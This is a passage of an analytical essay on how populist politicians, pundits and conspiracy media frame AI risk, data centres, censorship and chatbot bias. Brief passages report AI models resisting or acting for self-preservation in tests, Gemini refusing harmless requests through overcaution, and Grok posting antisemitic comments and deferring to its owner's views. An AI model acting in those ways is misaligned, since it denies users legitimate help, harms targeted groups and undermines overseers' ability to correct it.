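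Beck left out how often the model behaved this way, and the word "rebelling" implies a motive that the test didn't establish. He then added his own warning that humanity had denied its creator, and that AI might deny humanity in turn and kill it. He also expected AI to begin improving itself within a year at most. That timetable was his own, but according to Shepard and Birnbaum, AI's growing ability to improve itself was one of Amodei's two main reasons for calling for slower development in September 2026.

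Beck is most accurate when he lets a specialist talk. In Blaze Media's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explains on Beck's show what superintelligence means and that the companies intend to build it. Beck's warnings can also reach legislators. Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), an article about another of his warnings, appeared on 12 July, and the record of a House hearing held four days later includes it.

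The technical claim disappears in Beck's *Stargate's dark truth*, an article about a project by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others to build data centres and power plants. Beck describes AI as "the ultimate jailer" and its backers as the globalists who promoted lockdowns and insect-based diets. He briefly mentions a test in which an AI told to preserve itself began designing power systems, but doesn't say who ran it. By the end, he says the question is no longer whether to build AI but who is building it, and why.

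Beck's article presents AI as a jailer for elites, a role it could fill only if they could control it. Coxon and Hinton fear the reverse, that people won't be able to control AI. Research that made AI follow its owners' wishes more reliably would reduce the danger Coxon and Hinton describe but increase the one Beck describes, so someone who had read only Beck's article might reasonably oppose that research.

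Concentrated power is still a legitimate worry. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks. But claims about those risks need their own evidence, and Beck's is shaky. He quotes Ellison, Oracle's chairman, as predicting that citizens "will have to be on their best behavior" under AI surveillance. The words "have to" make a disturbing prediction sound like an order. They are missing when Sanders quotes the same remark in the *Wall Street Journal*, where citizens "will be on their best behavior" because cameras are always recording.

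### Data centres as the common target

Both populist camps regularly cover data centres. These are easier to show on television than superintelligence, and a town council can refuse them planning permission. According to StationLM, the title of the *War Room* episode of 10 April 2026 included "Stopping Data Centers From Destroying Central Florida". In March, Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with data centre moratoriums and 12 states considering statewide ones.

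Sen. Bernie Sanders uses local opposition to data centers to introduce broader fears about AI. In another statement, his office agrees with local officials about land, water and electricity, then argues that a moratorium is also needed because AI will eliminate tens of millions of jobs and may escape human control. His office thus presents one law as a way to prevent local harms, job losses and a loss of control over AI.

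The bill would address some of those harms much better than others. Blocking new data centres would limit the computing power available for training, which could slow advanced AI. But existing centres would keep running, and a moratorium on construction would not set rules for how the systems inside them behave. To try to stop companies from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards.

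Some of the factual claims are exaggerated. Stokes accuses Bannon of repeating the idea that AI is draining the country's aquifers, and links its popularity on the right to *Empire of AI*, a book by the left-leaning journalist Karen Hao. The book grossly overestimated the water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile, putting it at 1,000 times that of a city with 88,000 residents. By Stokes's figures, all American data centres together account for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption, though a national figure can't show whether a particular data centre uses too much water for a dry county. Stokes runs an AI company and has a stake in the debate, but he considers the strain on the electricity grid real. He also notes that household bills were rising long before ChatGPT.

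Sanders's electricity figures are inconsistent too. He told the Senate that a data centre Meta is building in Louisiana would use as much power as 1.2 million homes, but the figure in the *Wall Street Journal* is 1.6 million. Either amount would be enormous, so the discrepancy hurts his credibility more than his argument.

Both camps are divided over what to do. *War Room* wants to stop data centres from being built, but in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026), Beck advises towns to bargain hard. A town might refuse a data centre unless the company abolished local property tax or paid for 20% of everybody's electricity. A company could meet those terms and still lose control of its AI. On the left, Representative Ro Khanna appeared at Stanford with Sanders but rejected a moratorium. Khanna prefers to "steer" AI and regulate data centre growth on what he calls a "Singapore model",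 according to *‘Slow this thing down’*.

### What the two populisms share and where they part

When Bannon followed Sanders on stage in September 2026, he praised the senator for "a great job of summarizing the risk". They blamed almost the same people. Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI, and Bannon complained that AI executives wanted the public to bear the risks while they kept the profits. Both also speak for workers. Sanders invokes the free-trade era, and the populist coalition on the right that Perrotta describes wants to rebuild American manufacturing.

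A weakness of both the right-wing and left-wing versions is that blaming greedy owners makes replacing them or sharing their profits look like a solution. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Fortune reports that Trump floated a partnership between the government and AI companies within days of Sanders voicing a similar idea. Such schemes might distribute the gains more fairly, but they would not solve the control problem and could even give the public a financial stake in the companies' rapid growth.

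The two camps differ more clearly on welfare. In Blaze Media's *Elon Musk dropped a bloodcurdling AI bombshell for 2026* (2026), Beck accepts that AI may make huge numbers of workers unnecessary but condemns universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, as a plan by communists and "the Davos crowd" to pacify the population. He prefers the economist Milton Friedman's negative income tax, which would replace existing welfare programmes with payments that shrink gradually as a person earns more. But he too wants the government to send money to people whom AI has put out of work, so the two camps are closer than the language suggests.

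They also disagree about how far to trust government, and the right is itself divided. Sanders wants a new federal department with the power to approve or block advanced systems. Bannon trusts one president, whose ignorance of the issue Sanders called "truly embarrassing". Beck has taken both sides. Blaze Media reports that in one segment he argued that regulation would only give the government more power, and recommended self-control instead. In another, the physicist Max Tegmark told him that AI companies should have to meet safety standards as drug companies do, and Blaze Media reports that Beck signed and promoted a petition from Tegmark's institute. His distrust of government seems to weaken when a guest offers a concrete comparison.

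Sanders wants an arms-control treaty with China and cites Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that adversaries can make one. Beck's first priority is to keep China from controlling AI. Yet if China lacked the safeguards required by Sanders's data-centre bill, the bill's export ban could have much the same effect on China as the controls that hawks support.

Populists on the left and right raise different complaints about immigration. Ocasio-Cortez objects to the immigration agency ICE using AI companies' tools for surveillance. Bannon attacks technology companies for hiring foreign engineers on H-1B visas, although Sanders has also criticised those visas as a source of cheap labour. The two sides differ more on religion. Bannon and Beck describe superintelligence as blasphemy or a false god, while Sanders makes a secular argument that people need work for meaning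 and companionship.

### The argument within the right

Conservatives can oppose elites without taking Bannon's side. Wynton Hall of Breitbart, a pro-Trump news site, wrote *Code Red*, a book about AI and political power. On Bannon's own show, *War Room*, Hall argued that the left was using fear of job loss to sell redistribution. His argument challenges a position Bannon shares with Sanders. Hall has a point about the politics, since Sanders does move from predictions of unemployment to a tax on AI wealth. But a forecast can serve someone's agenda and still be right, and Beck's negative income tax shows that conservatives who believe the forecast also end up proposing payments.

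Two Fox News columnists published opposing views within a day of each other. In *AI alarm bells are ringing and Trump needs to take them seriously*, Peek (2026) urged the president to listen to the industry's calls for a slowdown. In *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, Marcus (2026) saw the same calls as a distraction from social media addiction and biased algorithms. The Daily Wire had already responded to Coxon's resignation with an article about "AI hysteria" that presented him as wanting governments to regulate AI and slow innovation.

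Sundance (2026) takes the suspicion furthest in *Barack Obama Tells Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries to Organize the AI Control*, an article on the right-wing site The Conservative Treehouse. Sundance recounts a conversation with an unnamed technology executive before the 2024 election. The executive predicted that Silicon Valley would return to the Democrats once its AI was ready, because a few giant companies needed regulation to shut out competitors. On this account, talk of "safety and security" is cover for a monopoly. Sundance attacks the same technology billionaires as Bannon, but for warning about AI, and in this view the law that Sanders wants would benefit them.

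## How AI safety became tied to disputes over censorship and misinformation

Sundance suspects that "safety" is cover for a monopoly. People on the right more often suspect that it is cover for censorship, and there is more evidence for that. AI companies restrict what their chatbots may say and call much of that work safety, and some of the restrictions have been political or foolish.

### One word for two kinds of restriction

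Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text, then tune it with further examples and ratings so that it answers some requests and refuses others. The same methods stop a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen and from telling an ethnic joke, and companies describe both results as safety. The word already had political associations because social media firms called their content moderation departments "trust and safety".

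The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 covered both meanings of AI safety. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also warned that irresponsible uses of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", as quoted by the think tank Brookings. Conservatives who objected to the equity provisions had little reason to treat the reporting requirement as a separate matter.

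Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began treating AI safety and content moderation as one project in June 2023. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". If he is right, nobody needs to worry about losing control of AI, and the only dispute left is over who controls it. In the same essay, according to Fortune (2023), he accused "partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their views on what would become "the control layer for everything in the world". He called them the thought police. That October he published a list of ideas he considered bad, which Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduces. The list includes "existential risk" and "trust and safety" as names for a single campaign against technology.

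In Andreessen's view, would-be censors have a motive to spread fear of extinction because it can be used to justify control over AI, including what AI says. Some of them may be doing this, but Andreessen would need to show that the people warning about extinction are the ones who want to police opinions, and the two groups don't match well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that many safety researchers regard bias and misinformation as marginal to their field.

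Elon Musk combined the two fears differently. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he tweeted that training AI to be "woke" amounted to lying and would have "deadly" consequences, according to Fortune (2023). Users soon found that ChatGPT refused to write a poem praising Donald Trump but would write one about Joe Biden. The conservative radio station 860 AM The Answer later retold Musk's warning in its most extreme form. Musk said other companies' chatbots had rated misgendering someone as worse than nuclear war, so a very powerful AI might decide that the only certain way to stop misgendering was to kill all humans.

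Musk and AI safety researchers both warn that an AI could cause human extinction by pursuing a badly chosen goal to an extreme. The researchers worry that nobody knows how to give AI the right goals, while Musk objects that liberals have been choosing them. His explanation makes a rival chatbot with different politics look like a safety measure, and his company xAI launched one, Grok, in November 2023.

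### What happened to misinformation research

Republicans had already fought a similar battle over research on false claims. In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory and several partners tracked rumours about the election and reported some posts to social media platforms, which decided how to respond. The researchers considered this a public service, but Republican investigators in the House thought the government was using a university to do what the First Amendment forbids it to do itself. The New York Sun's *Congressional Report on Social Media Censorship Unravels the Government’s ‘Ministry of Truth’* presented the investigators' account, in which work against foreign influence "quickly mutated" to cover what Americans said.

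The investigators had a real grievance. Mark Zuckerberg told the House Judiciary Committee in 2024 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed his company to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes. In June 2024, in the main lawsuit over such pressure, the Supreme Court reversed an order limiting officials' contacts with the platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek it. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. But critics extended the complaint from officials who pressured platforms to almost anyone who studied falsehoods, whether or not they had asked for a post to be removed.

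In February 2024 a House subcommittee extended accusations of censorship to AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, had given teams multi-million-dollar grants to develop software that helps people find and answer false claims. The subcommittee called the software "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools". *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, from the office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, repeats the phrase. The conservative site Townhall (2024) quoted the same passage and told readers that the "censorship industrial complex" was now more powerful than ever. A hearing record of the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government lists Biden's AI order alongside a bill by Representative Thomas Massie to cut off federal money for disinformation research.

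Stanford spent heavily on lawyers to answer lawsuits and subpoenas. The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left in late 2023, and by June 2024 the university had let several staff contracts lapse, including that of the observatory's research manager, Renée DiResta. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its child safety work would continue. In April 2025, with Trump back in office, the NSF began cancelling grants for misinformation research, which achieved much of what Massie had wanted without his bill.

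### From Gemini's Vikings to the House letters

Also in February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of historical figures such as Vikings, popes and American founders, and received images of people of historically implausible races. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Google had tuned the image generator to avoid violent and sexually explicit pictures, among other things, and to show a range of people in response to requests for, say, football players, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024).

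By Google's account, this was a small alignment failure in which engineers gave a system a rough version of what they wanted, and it applied the instruction where they didn't want it. Andreessen rejected that account, saying "It is 100% intentional" that December in remarks published by MRC Free Speech America (2024). (The Media Research Center, which runs that project, also publishes NewsBusters.) He added that AI companies hid their censors behind names such as "trust and safety". Each explanation is partly right, because Google chose to promote diversity in its pictures but probably did not intend the system to apply that instruction to Vikings.

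Also in December 2024, the House subcommittee published a second report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of coercing AI developers into suppressing content. On 13 March 2025, the House Judiciary Committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to companies including Adobe and Alphabet about "Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies", according to an index kept by the committee.

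In November 2025, Jordan subpoenaed Sam Altman for information on OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments, as Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports. He feared that rules against disinformation and harmful content in places such as the European Union, Britain and Brazil would make it harder for Americans to speak freely on AI and other online platforms. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) announced letters reminding ten companies, including xAI, to hand over their communications, even auto-deleting messages, with European regulators.

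The argument that mattered most for AI safety policy came from the Senate Commerce Committee. In a report on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the committee reminded members who were considering new AI agencies that Congress had created CISA with bipartisan support to protect national security. Under Biden, the committee argued, CISA became an "unaccountable censorship agency". The objection applies to any AI regulator, including one whose founders care only about preventing catastrophe. It has some basis, since CISA did pass complaints about election posts to platforms. But it is a better argument for a narrow mandate than against creating an agency, because a regulator that could test only for weapons and loss of control would have little opportunity to police opinions.

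### The July 2025 order and what followed

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order on the AI the government buys. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The White House's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". Its first example of this threat is Gemini's pictures, though it doesn't name Google.

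Under the order, federal agencies may now buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate the private market, but it gives large suppliers a reason to change the products they sell there, because they may not want to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else.

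The White House budget office turned the principles into instructions that December. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to collect at least four things from each vendor: its rules on acceptable use, its summary of how the model was built and tested, its guidance for users, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies could also ask for a model's hidden instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that give it matched questions about opposing political positions. Safety advocates have sought similar disclosures for years, but for a different purpose. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

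Agencies have applied the order unevenly. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that drew more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies found "unbiased AI principles" too vague. One trade coalition said contractors who only resell or operate someone else's model could not guarantee that the model was neutral.

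The GSA conceded on the wording. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the new clause mostly drops the phrase, along with the ban on partisan judgments, and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual. But the government may still test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. This list again puts safety and ideology together, this time in a Republican administration's contracts. The Pentagon kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that made compliance mandatory and supplied templates for enforcing the principles.

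The administration also wants legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) reports that the White House organised its March 2026 proposals around what David Sacks, its AI adviser, called the "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. The list has no separate heading for catastrophic risk.

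### How far the models lean

The critics are right about the direction of the slant. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites three studies finding that language models tend to lean left on American politics. Rozado (2024) gave the models political questionnaires. Motoki and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to answer as a supporter of one side. Westwood and colleagues (2025) showed Americans the models' answers to political questions and asked which way they leaned, and even Democrats tended to see a leftward slant. That result is harder to dismiss than a questionnaire score because it concerns the kind of answers users read. Companies have since replaced the models tested in all three studies, so the findings are a weak guide to how far current models lean.

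They also don't establish that anyone put the slant there on purpose. It could come from company policy, but also from the training text or the preferences of the people who rate answers. One of the order's own examples, a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, suggests the slant was not planned. Gemini gave such an answer about Caitlyn Jenner, which disgusted Musk, but the Daily Dot reports that Grok, which Musk had promoted as the anti-woke alternative, gave a nearly identical one.

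The models also show bias as researchers use the term. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite work that found racial and gender biases in how models summarise political news.

### Grok and the fears of the left

Liberals have their own version of Andreessen's worry that whoever tunes a chatbot can shape what millions of people believe. They also fear deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images. In January 2024, a political consultant used an AI imitation of Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their primary. Liberals also fear that chatbots will spread propaganda through conversation. They have some reason to, since experiments that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite found that chatbots can change people's voting intentions and promote conspiracy beliefs.

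Liberals found an example of political bias in Grok, as conservatives had in Gemini. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, xAI updated the chatbot's public instructions to say it should not "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concluded that both its training and the material it drew on had probably contributed. The Associated Press reported the same month that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question, which is close to what liberals mean by a chatbot tuned to its owner's politics.

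xAI and Google each adjusted a model for a political purpose and got embarrassing results: Grok praised Hitler, and Gemini generated images of Black Vikings. There is no need to assume that Musk or Google wanted these results. Both cases support safety researchers' argument that developers have imperfect control over their products, but partisans mostly use them as evidence about the other side's motives.

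Trump signed his order about two weeks after Grok's posts. The order's neutrality rule might not have stopped them, because vendors can comply by disclosing a model's instructions, and xAI had published Grok's. The order's truth-seeking principle would be a bigger obstacle for a chatbot that spreads antisemitic falsehoods, if an agency chose to enforce it.

### What people want, and what accusations of bias do

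The public seems less sharply divided than the politicians. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans, conducted through online panels in March 2024, shortly after the Gemini controversy. Respondents rated how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The table gives the averages.

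| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable answers | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans valued reducing bias almost as much as safety. Their ratings fell sharply only for the last feature, which is closest to what critics accused Google of doing. Supporters of the Democratic Party and of Germany's Greens rated all four features higher than other respondents did. Surprisingly, people who cared more about free speech were also slightly more supportive of safety measures and reducing bias. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think a chatbot's output deserves the same protection as a person's speech.

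The wording limits what the survey can show. "Illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" could mean bomb instructions or insults, so the safety question contains the same ambiguity that politicians fight over. A conservative who thinks chatbots are woke could also rate "reducing bias" highly. Respondents may also want a feature in a product without wanting the government to require it.

Accusations of bias can change how people respond to a chatbot, regardless of what it says. In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

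Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One saw a blank screen. Another read that AI has biases in no particular direction and that companies try to correct them. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. One of these two also saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party, either Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

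On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the blank-screen group, 0.93 points after the plain partisan warning, and 0.86 points after the version with the photograph. The photograph version therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief altogether dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Those who saw the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more.

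The warning reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness among both Democrats and Republicans, with no statistically significant difference between them. Republicans in the blank-screen group were already more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them, perhaps because right-wing media had been telling them so. Such a warning would be useful against a chatbot that spreads propaganda, but here it made an accurate argument less effective at correcting people's mistakes. Even so, the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect, and the experiment tested only one short conversation about economics, not the effect of hearing for years that AI is a tool of the other party.

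### How exposed AI safety is

This vocabulary has already caused problems for safety researchers. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the centre went on testing advanced models. The AI Action Plan, published by the White House on the same day as the "woke AI" order, told officials to remove misinformation and DEI from a federal guide to AI risks, but also to assess the most capable models for national security dangers. The administration has therefore shown that it can attack safety work it associates with censorship while keeping some of the work on security risks.

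AI safety also has protection that misinformation research lacked. Private donors such as Coefficient Giving and the AI companies themselves pay for much of the work, so a hostile NSF could do it less damage. Misinformation researchers judged what real voters had said, many of them conservatives, and each removed post gave someone a grievance. Testing whether a model resists being shut down doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Some critics call safety advocates woke, but populists such as Bannon share the advocates' fear of AI companies.

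Safety researchers are most exposed when they work privately with officials and companies. Government testers examine models before release and tell developers what worries them. A suspicious committee chairman could see this as much like Stanford's arrangement with the platforms, and answering subpoenas is expensive even for people who have done nothing wrong.

A bill that Representative Harriet Hageman introduced in June 2026 would let Americans sue any federal employee who coerced or even "encouraged" an AI provider to alter outputs because of viewpoint or ideology, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). An official who asked a company to block instructions for making a pathogen should be safe from such a suit, but one who asked it to make a model less persuasive about election fraud or extremist politics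 might not be. On a literal reading of the office's description, an official who enforced Trump's order by asking a vendor to remove DEI from its model might also be at risk.

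## How conspiracy media fit AI into existing plots

Conspiracy media tend to begin with a villain their audience already knows, such as the globalists or the devil, and give that villain AI as a new tool, whereas disputes about AI censorship usually begin with something an official or a company did. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) defines a conspiracy theory as the assumption that malicious groups, plotting in secret, deliberately cause important events, and notes that the launch of 5G mobile networks inspired a theory that 5G radiation had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) mentions a social media claim that COVID-19 vaccines secretly contained AI nanotechnology.

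### A new tool for the global elite

Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, runs Natural News, a site that mixes alternative medicine with conspiracy theories. On 23 September 2026 the site published *The Final Chapter for Humanity is Now In Play*, a version of the old theory that a global elite wants to get rid of most of humanity. The theory's weak point was always that rich people need workers, but the article claims that with AI the establishment "no longer needs our labor or our cognition". The article treats mass unemployment as a motive for mass murder, whereas Sanders cites forecasts of it to argue for a tax on AI companies.

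Two earlier articles on the site promote books with similar plots. Natural News' *The Death Centers* (2026) describes a book claiming that data centres exist to gestate "a superintelligence designed to replace humanity", not to serve customers. The site tagged the article with "5g" and "Project Blue Beam", an older theory in which the authorities fake a divine appearance in the sky. Natural News' *The Glyph of Armageddon* (2026) covers a book by Steve Quayle in which bankers, occultists and tech billionaires follow an ancient script to cut the world's population from 8 billion to 500 million. The survivors would be hybrids, AI-powered robots and "demonically-possessed shells", though the plot would be much the same without the AI.

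Adams also borrows from AI safety researchers. In *How to Survive the AI Human Extermination Agenda* (13 July 2026), he cites safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the danger and adds that AI "will almost certainly attempt to exterminate us". This is close to the danger such researchers describe, but they fear a disaster that nobody intends, while the word "agenda" suggests that somebody planned it. The remedy also changes, because people can follow advice on how to survive without legislators doing anything.

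Adams's business offers an AI model called Enoch. Brighteon, his video and social media brand, advertises that the model runs on a phone without an internet connection, so that nobody can censor it or spy on its users. Offering such a model is consistent with warning that the wrong people control AI, but much harder to reconcile with warning that AI itself will turn on humanity.

### Demons and the Antichrist

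Religious interpretations of AI are common well beyond fringe media. Joe Allen, who covers AI for Bannon's *War Room*, told Salon that many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims feel "enormous apprehension" about it because of jobs, surveillance or the possibility that building superintelligence is blasphemous. Allen doubted that Bannon meant his "four horsemen" literally, but thought he was more literal when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit.

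Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, reverses the usual end-times story about technology, in which the inventor is the suspect. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, beginning on 15 September 2025, and recordings leaked. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* reports that Reuters, The Guardian and The Washington Post also obtained transcripts and confirmed that they were authentic.

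Thiel argues that people who fear technology will destroy the world may accept a world government strong enough to stop it, and he identifies that government with the Antichrist. He said "one world or not" was in a sense the same question as "antichrist or Armageddon", according to the religion magazine Arc. By this argument, anyone who spreads the fear helps the Antichrist, whatever they intend. In the 17th or 18th century, Thiel said, the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove, but today he would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg, as Gizmodo reports. In the second lecture he added the philosopher Nick Bostrom and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Reason (2025).

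Thiel also found signs of the coming world government in financial regulation, complaining about tax treaties and sanctions. "It's become quite difficult to hide one's money," he said in remarks that SpaceDaily published.

The lectures do not quite meet Zhao and colleagues' definition of a conspiracy theory, because the legionnaires aren't plotting. Fortune (2026) reports that in Thiel's account they are not consciously aligned with anything sinister. Thiel also raises a serious objection to a worldwide halt to advanced AI, which is that somebody would have to enforce it, and a body with that much power could abuse it. But this objection applies to one remedy and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

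The religious framing makes Thiel's suspicion hard to rebut. According to Fortune, he relies on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose Antichrist is attractive and promises peace. If the Antichrist is expected to sound reasonable, a reasonable proposal for AI safety looks more suspicious than an unreasonable one. The same scripture can also support the opposite accusation. Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance technology.

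Baker recounts in *The Church of Silicon* that Thiel had personally funded Yudkowsky's research for years. Yudkowsky replied to the lectures by pointing out that authorities from several Christian denominations consider Thiel's reading incompatible with conventional belief.

Some religious conservatives reject the demonic interpretation too. *Data Centers, Demons, and the De-Churching of America* (Johnson, 2026), published in the Protestant journal American Reformer, compares data centre hearings in Kentucky to Pentecostal revival meetings, with Big Tech as "a legion of demons" and local officials confessing their sins. Johnson blames a loss of faith in God's providence and thinks most of the protesters are unchurched. The scenes he describes, such as a chant of "Shame!", can't establish whether the protesters go to church.

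### Joe Allen and transhumanism

Allen is the main link between *War Room* and a third set of plots, about transhumanism. Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* lists him as *War Room*'s transhumanism editor, and his book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* came out in 2023. In an interview covered by Blaze Media, he defines transhumanism as the quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". Elsewhere he calls it "essentially a religious worldview". He studied religion through cognitive science and human evolution for his master's degree at Boston University.

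Transhumanism is a real movement, and its members are open about it. Yudkowsky started out on the Extropians mailing list, which belonged to the movement. Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, staged a debate with Allen, whom it advertised in *Philosophy* as Bannon's "anti-transhumanist attack dog". A critic can fairly argue that some people building AI want to change what humans are, and that the rest of the public was never asked.

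The argument comes closer to a conspiracy theory when it claims that a whole ruling class secretly holds the movement's beliefs. In February 2025, shortly after the announcement of the Stargate data centre project, Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quoted Allen's book and described transhumanism as a "fanatical ideology" that many leaders in business, politics and science embrace. Some technology executives hold such views. But a company can build a data centre simply to make money, and an idea can spread among powerful people without their coordinating.

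Allen distances himself from the fringe, telling Salon that Alex Jones of Infowars takes the singularity "entirely too seriously", while ordinary conservatives either don't know about the technology or don't care. (The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes uncontrollable.) In Allen's description, Jones is at one end of a range of opinion on the right, but the remark doesn't show how often Infowars discusses AI.

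### How a conspiracy theory differs from a justified suspicion

Data centres provide an example of each. In 2026 hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against the approval of the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports their complaint that the project was approved without adequate public consultation. The complaint concerns a particular decision by identifiable officials, and anyone can check it against the hearing dates and the notices residents received. It assumes only that developers like quick approvals. Even if the residents turn out to be wrong, their suspicion is still reasonable.

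*The Death Centers* makes a different kind of claim. AI companies openly say that they want to build superintelligence, but the book adds a hidden purpose, the replacement of humanity. A great many engineers, investors and officials would have to conceal this purpose or fail to notice it. It is also hard to say what evidence could disprove the claim, since a believer can call a data centre's services a cover story even if millions of customers use them.

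Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in Stratos, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. Richards reports that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation lawsuit. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that independent researchers had found little sign of a coordinated Chinese campaign.

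Foreign governments do help spread these claims, however. Alethea, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, reports that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media spread the message that America hoards power and water for its elites. The Russian broadcaster RT has circulated clips of the former Fox News host Tucker Carlson claiming that data centres are aimed at "micromanaging population". Amplifying an American's claim in this way is different from organising a protest in Utah.

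### Whether conspiracy-minded people fear AI more

People prone to conspiracy theories seem to dislike AI more, but the difference is modest. Stein and colleagues surveyed 298 Americans recruited online. They measured conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect secret activity behind events, with statements such as "many important things happen in the world, which the public is never informed about". People who scored higher had more negative attitudes to AI (β = −0.22, where 0 means no relationship and −1 roughly a perfect inverse one). Conspiracy mentality explained 4% of the variation in attitudes beyond what age, gender and other personality traits explained. Stein and colleagues caution that objections to AI may be justified.

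In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) found stronger relationships among 788 mostly young Turkish adults recruited through social media and internet forums. Scores on their new scale of AI conspiracy beliefs correlated at 0.51 with general conspiracy belief and at 0.56 to 0.65 with three kinds of anxiety about AI.

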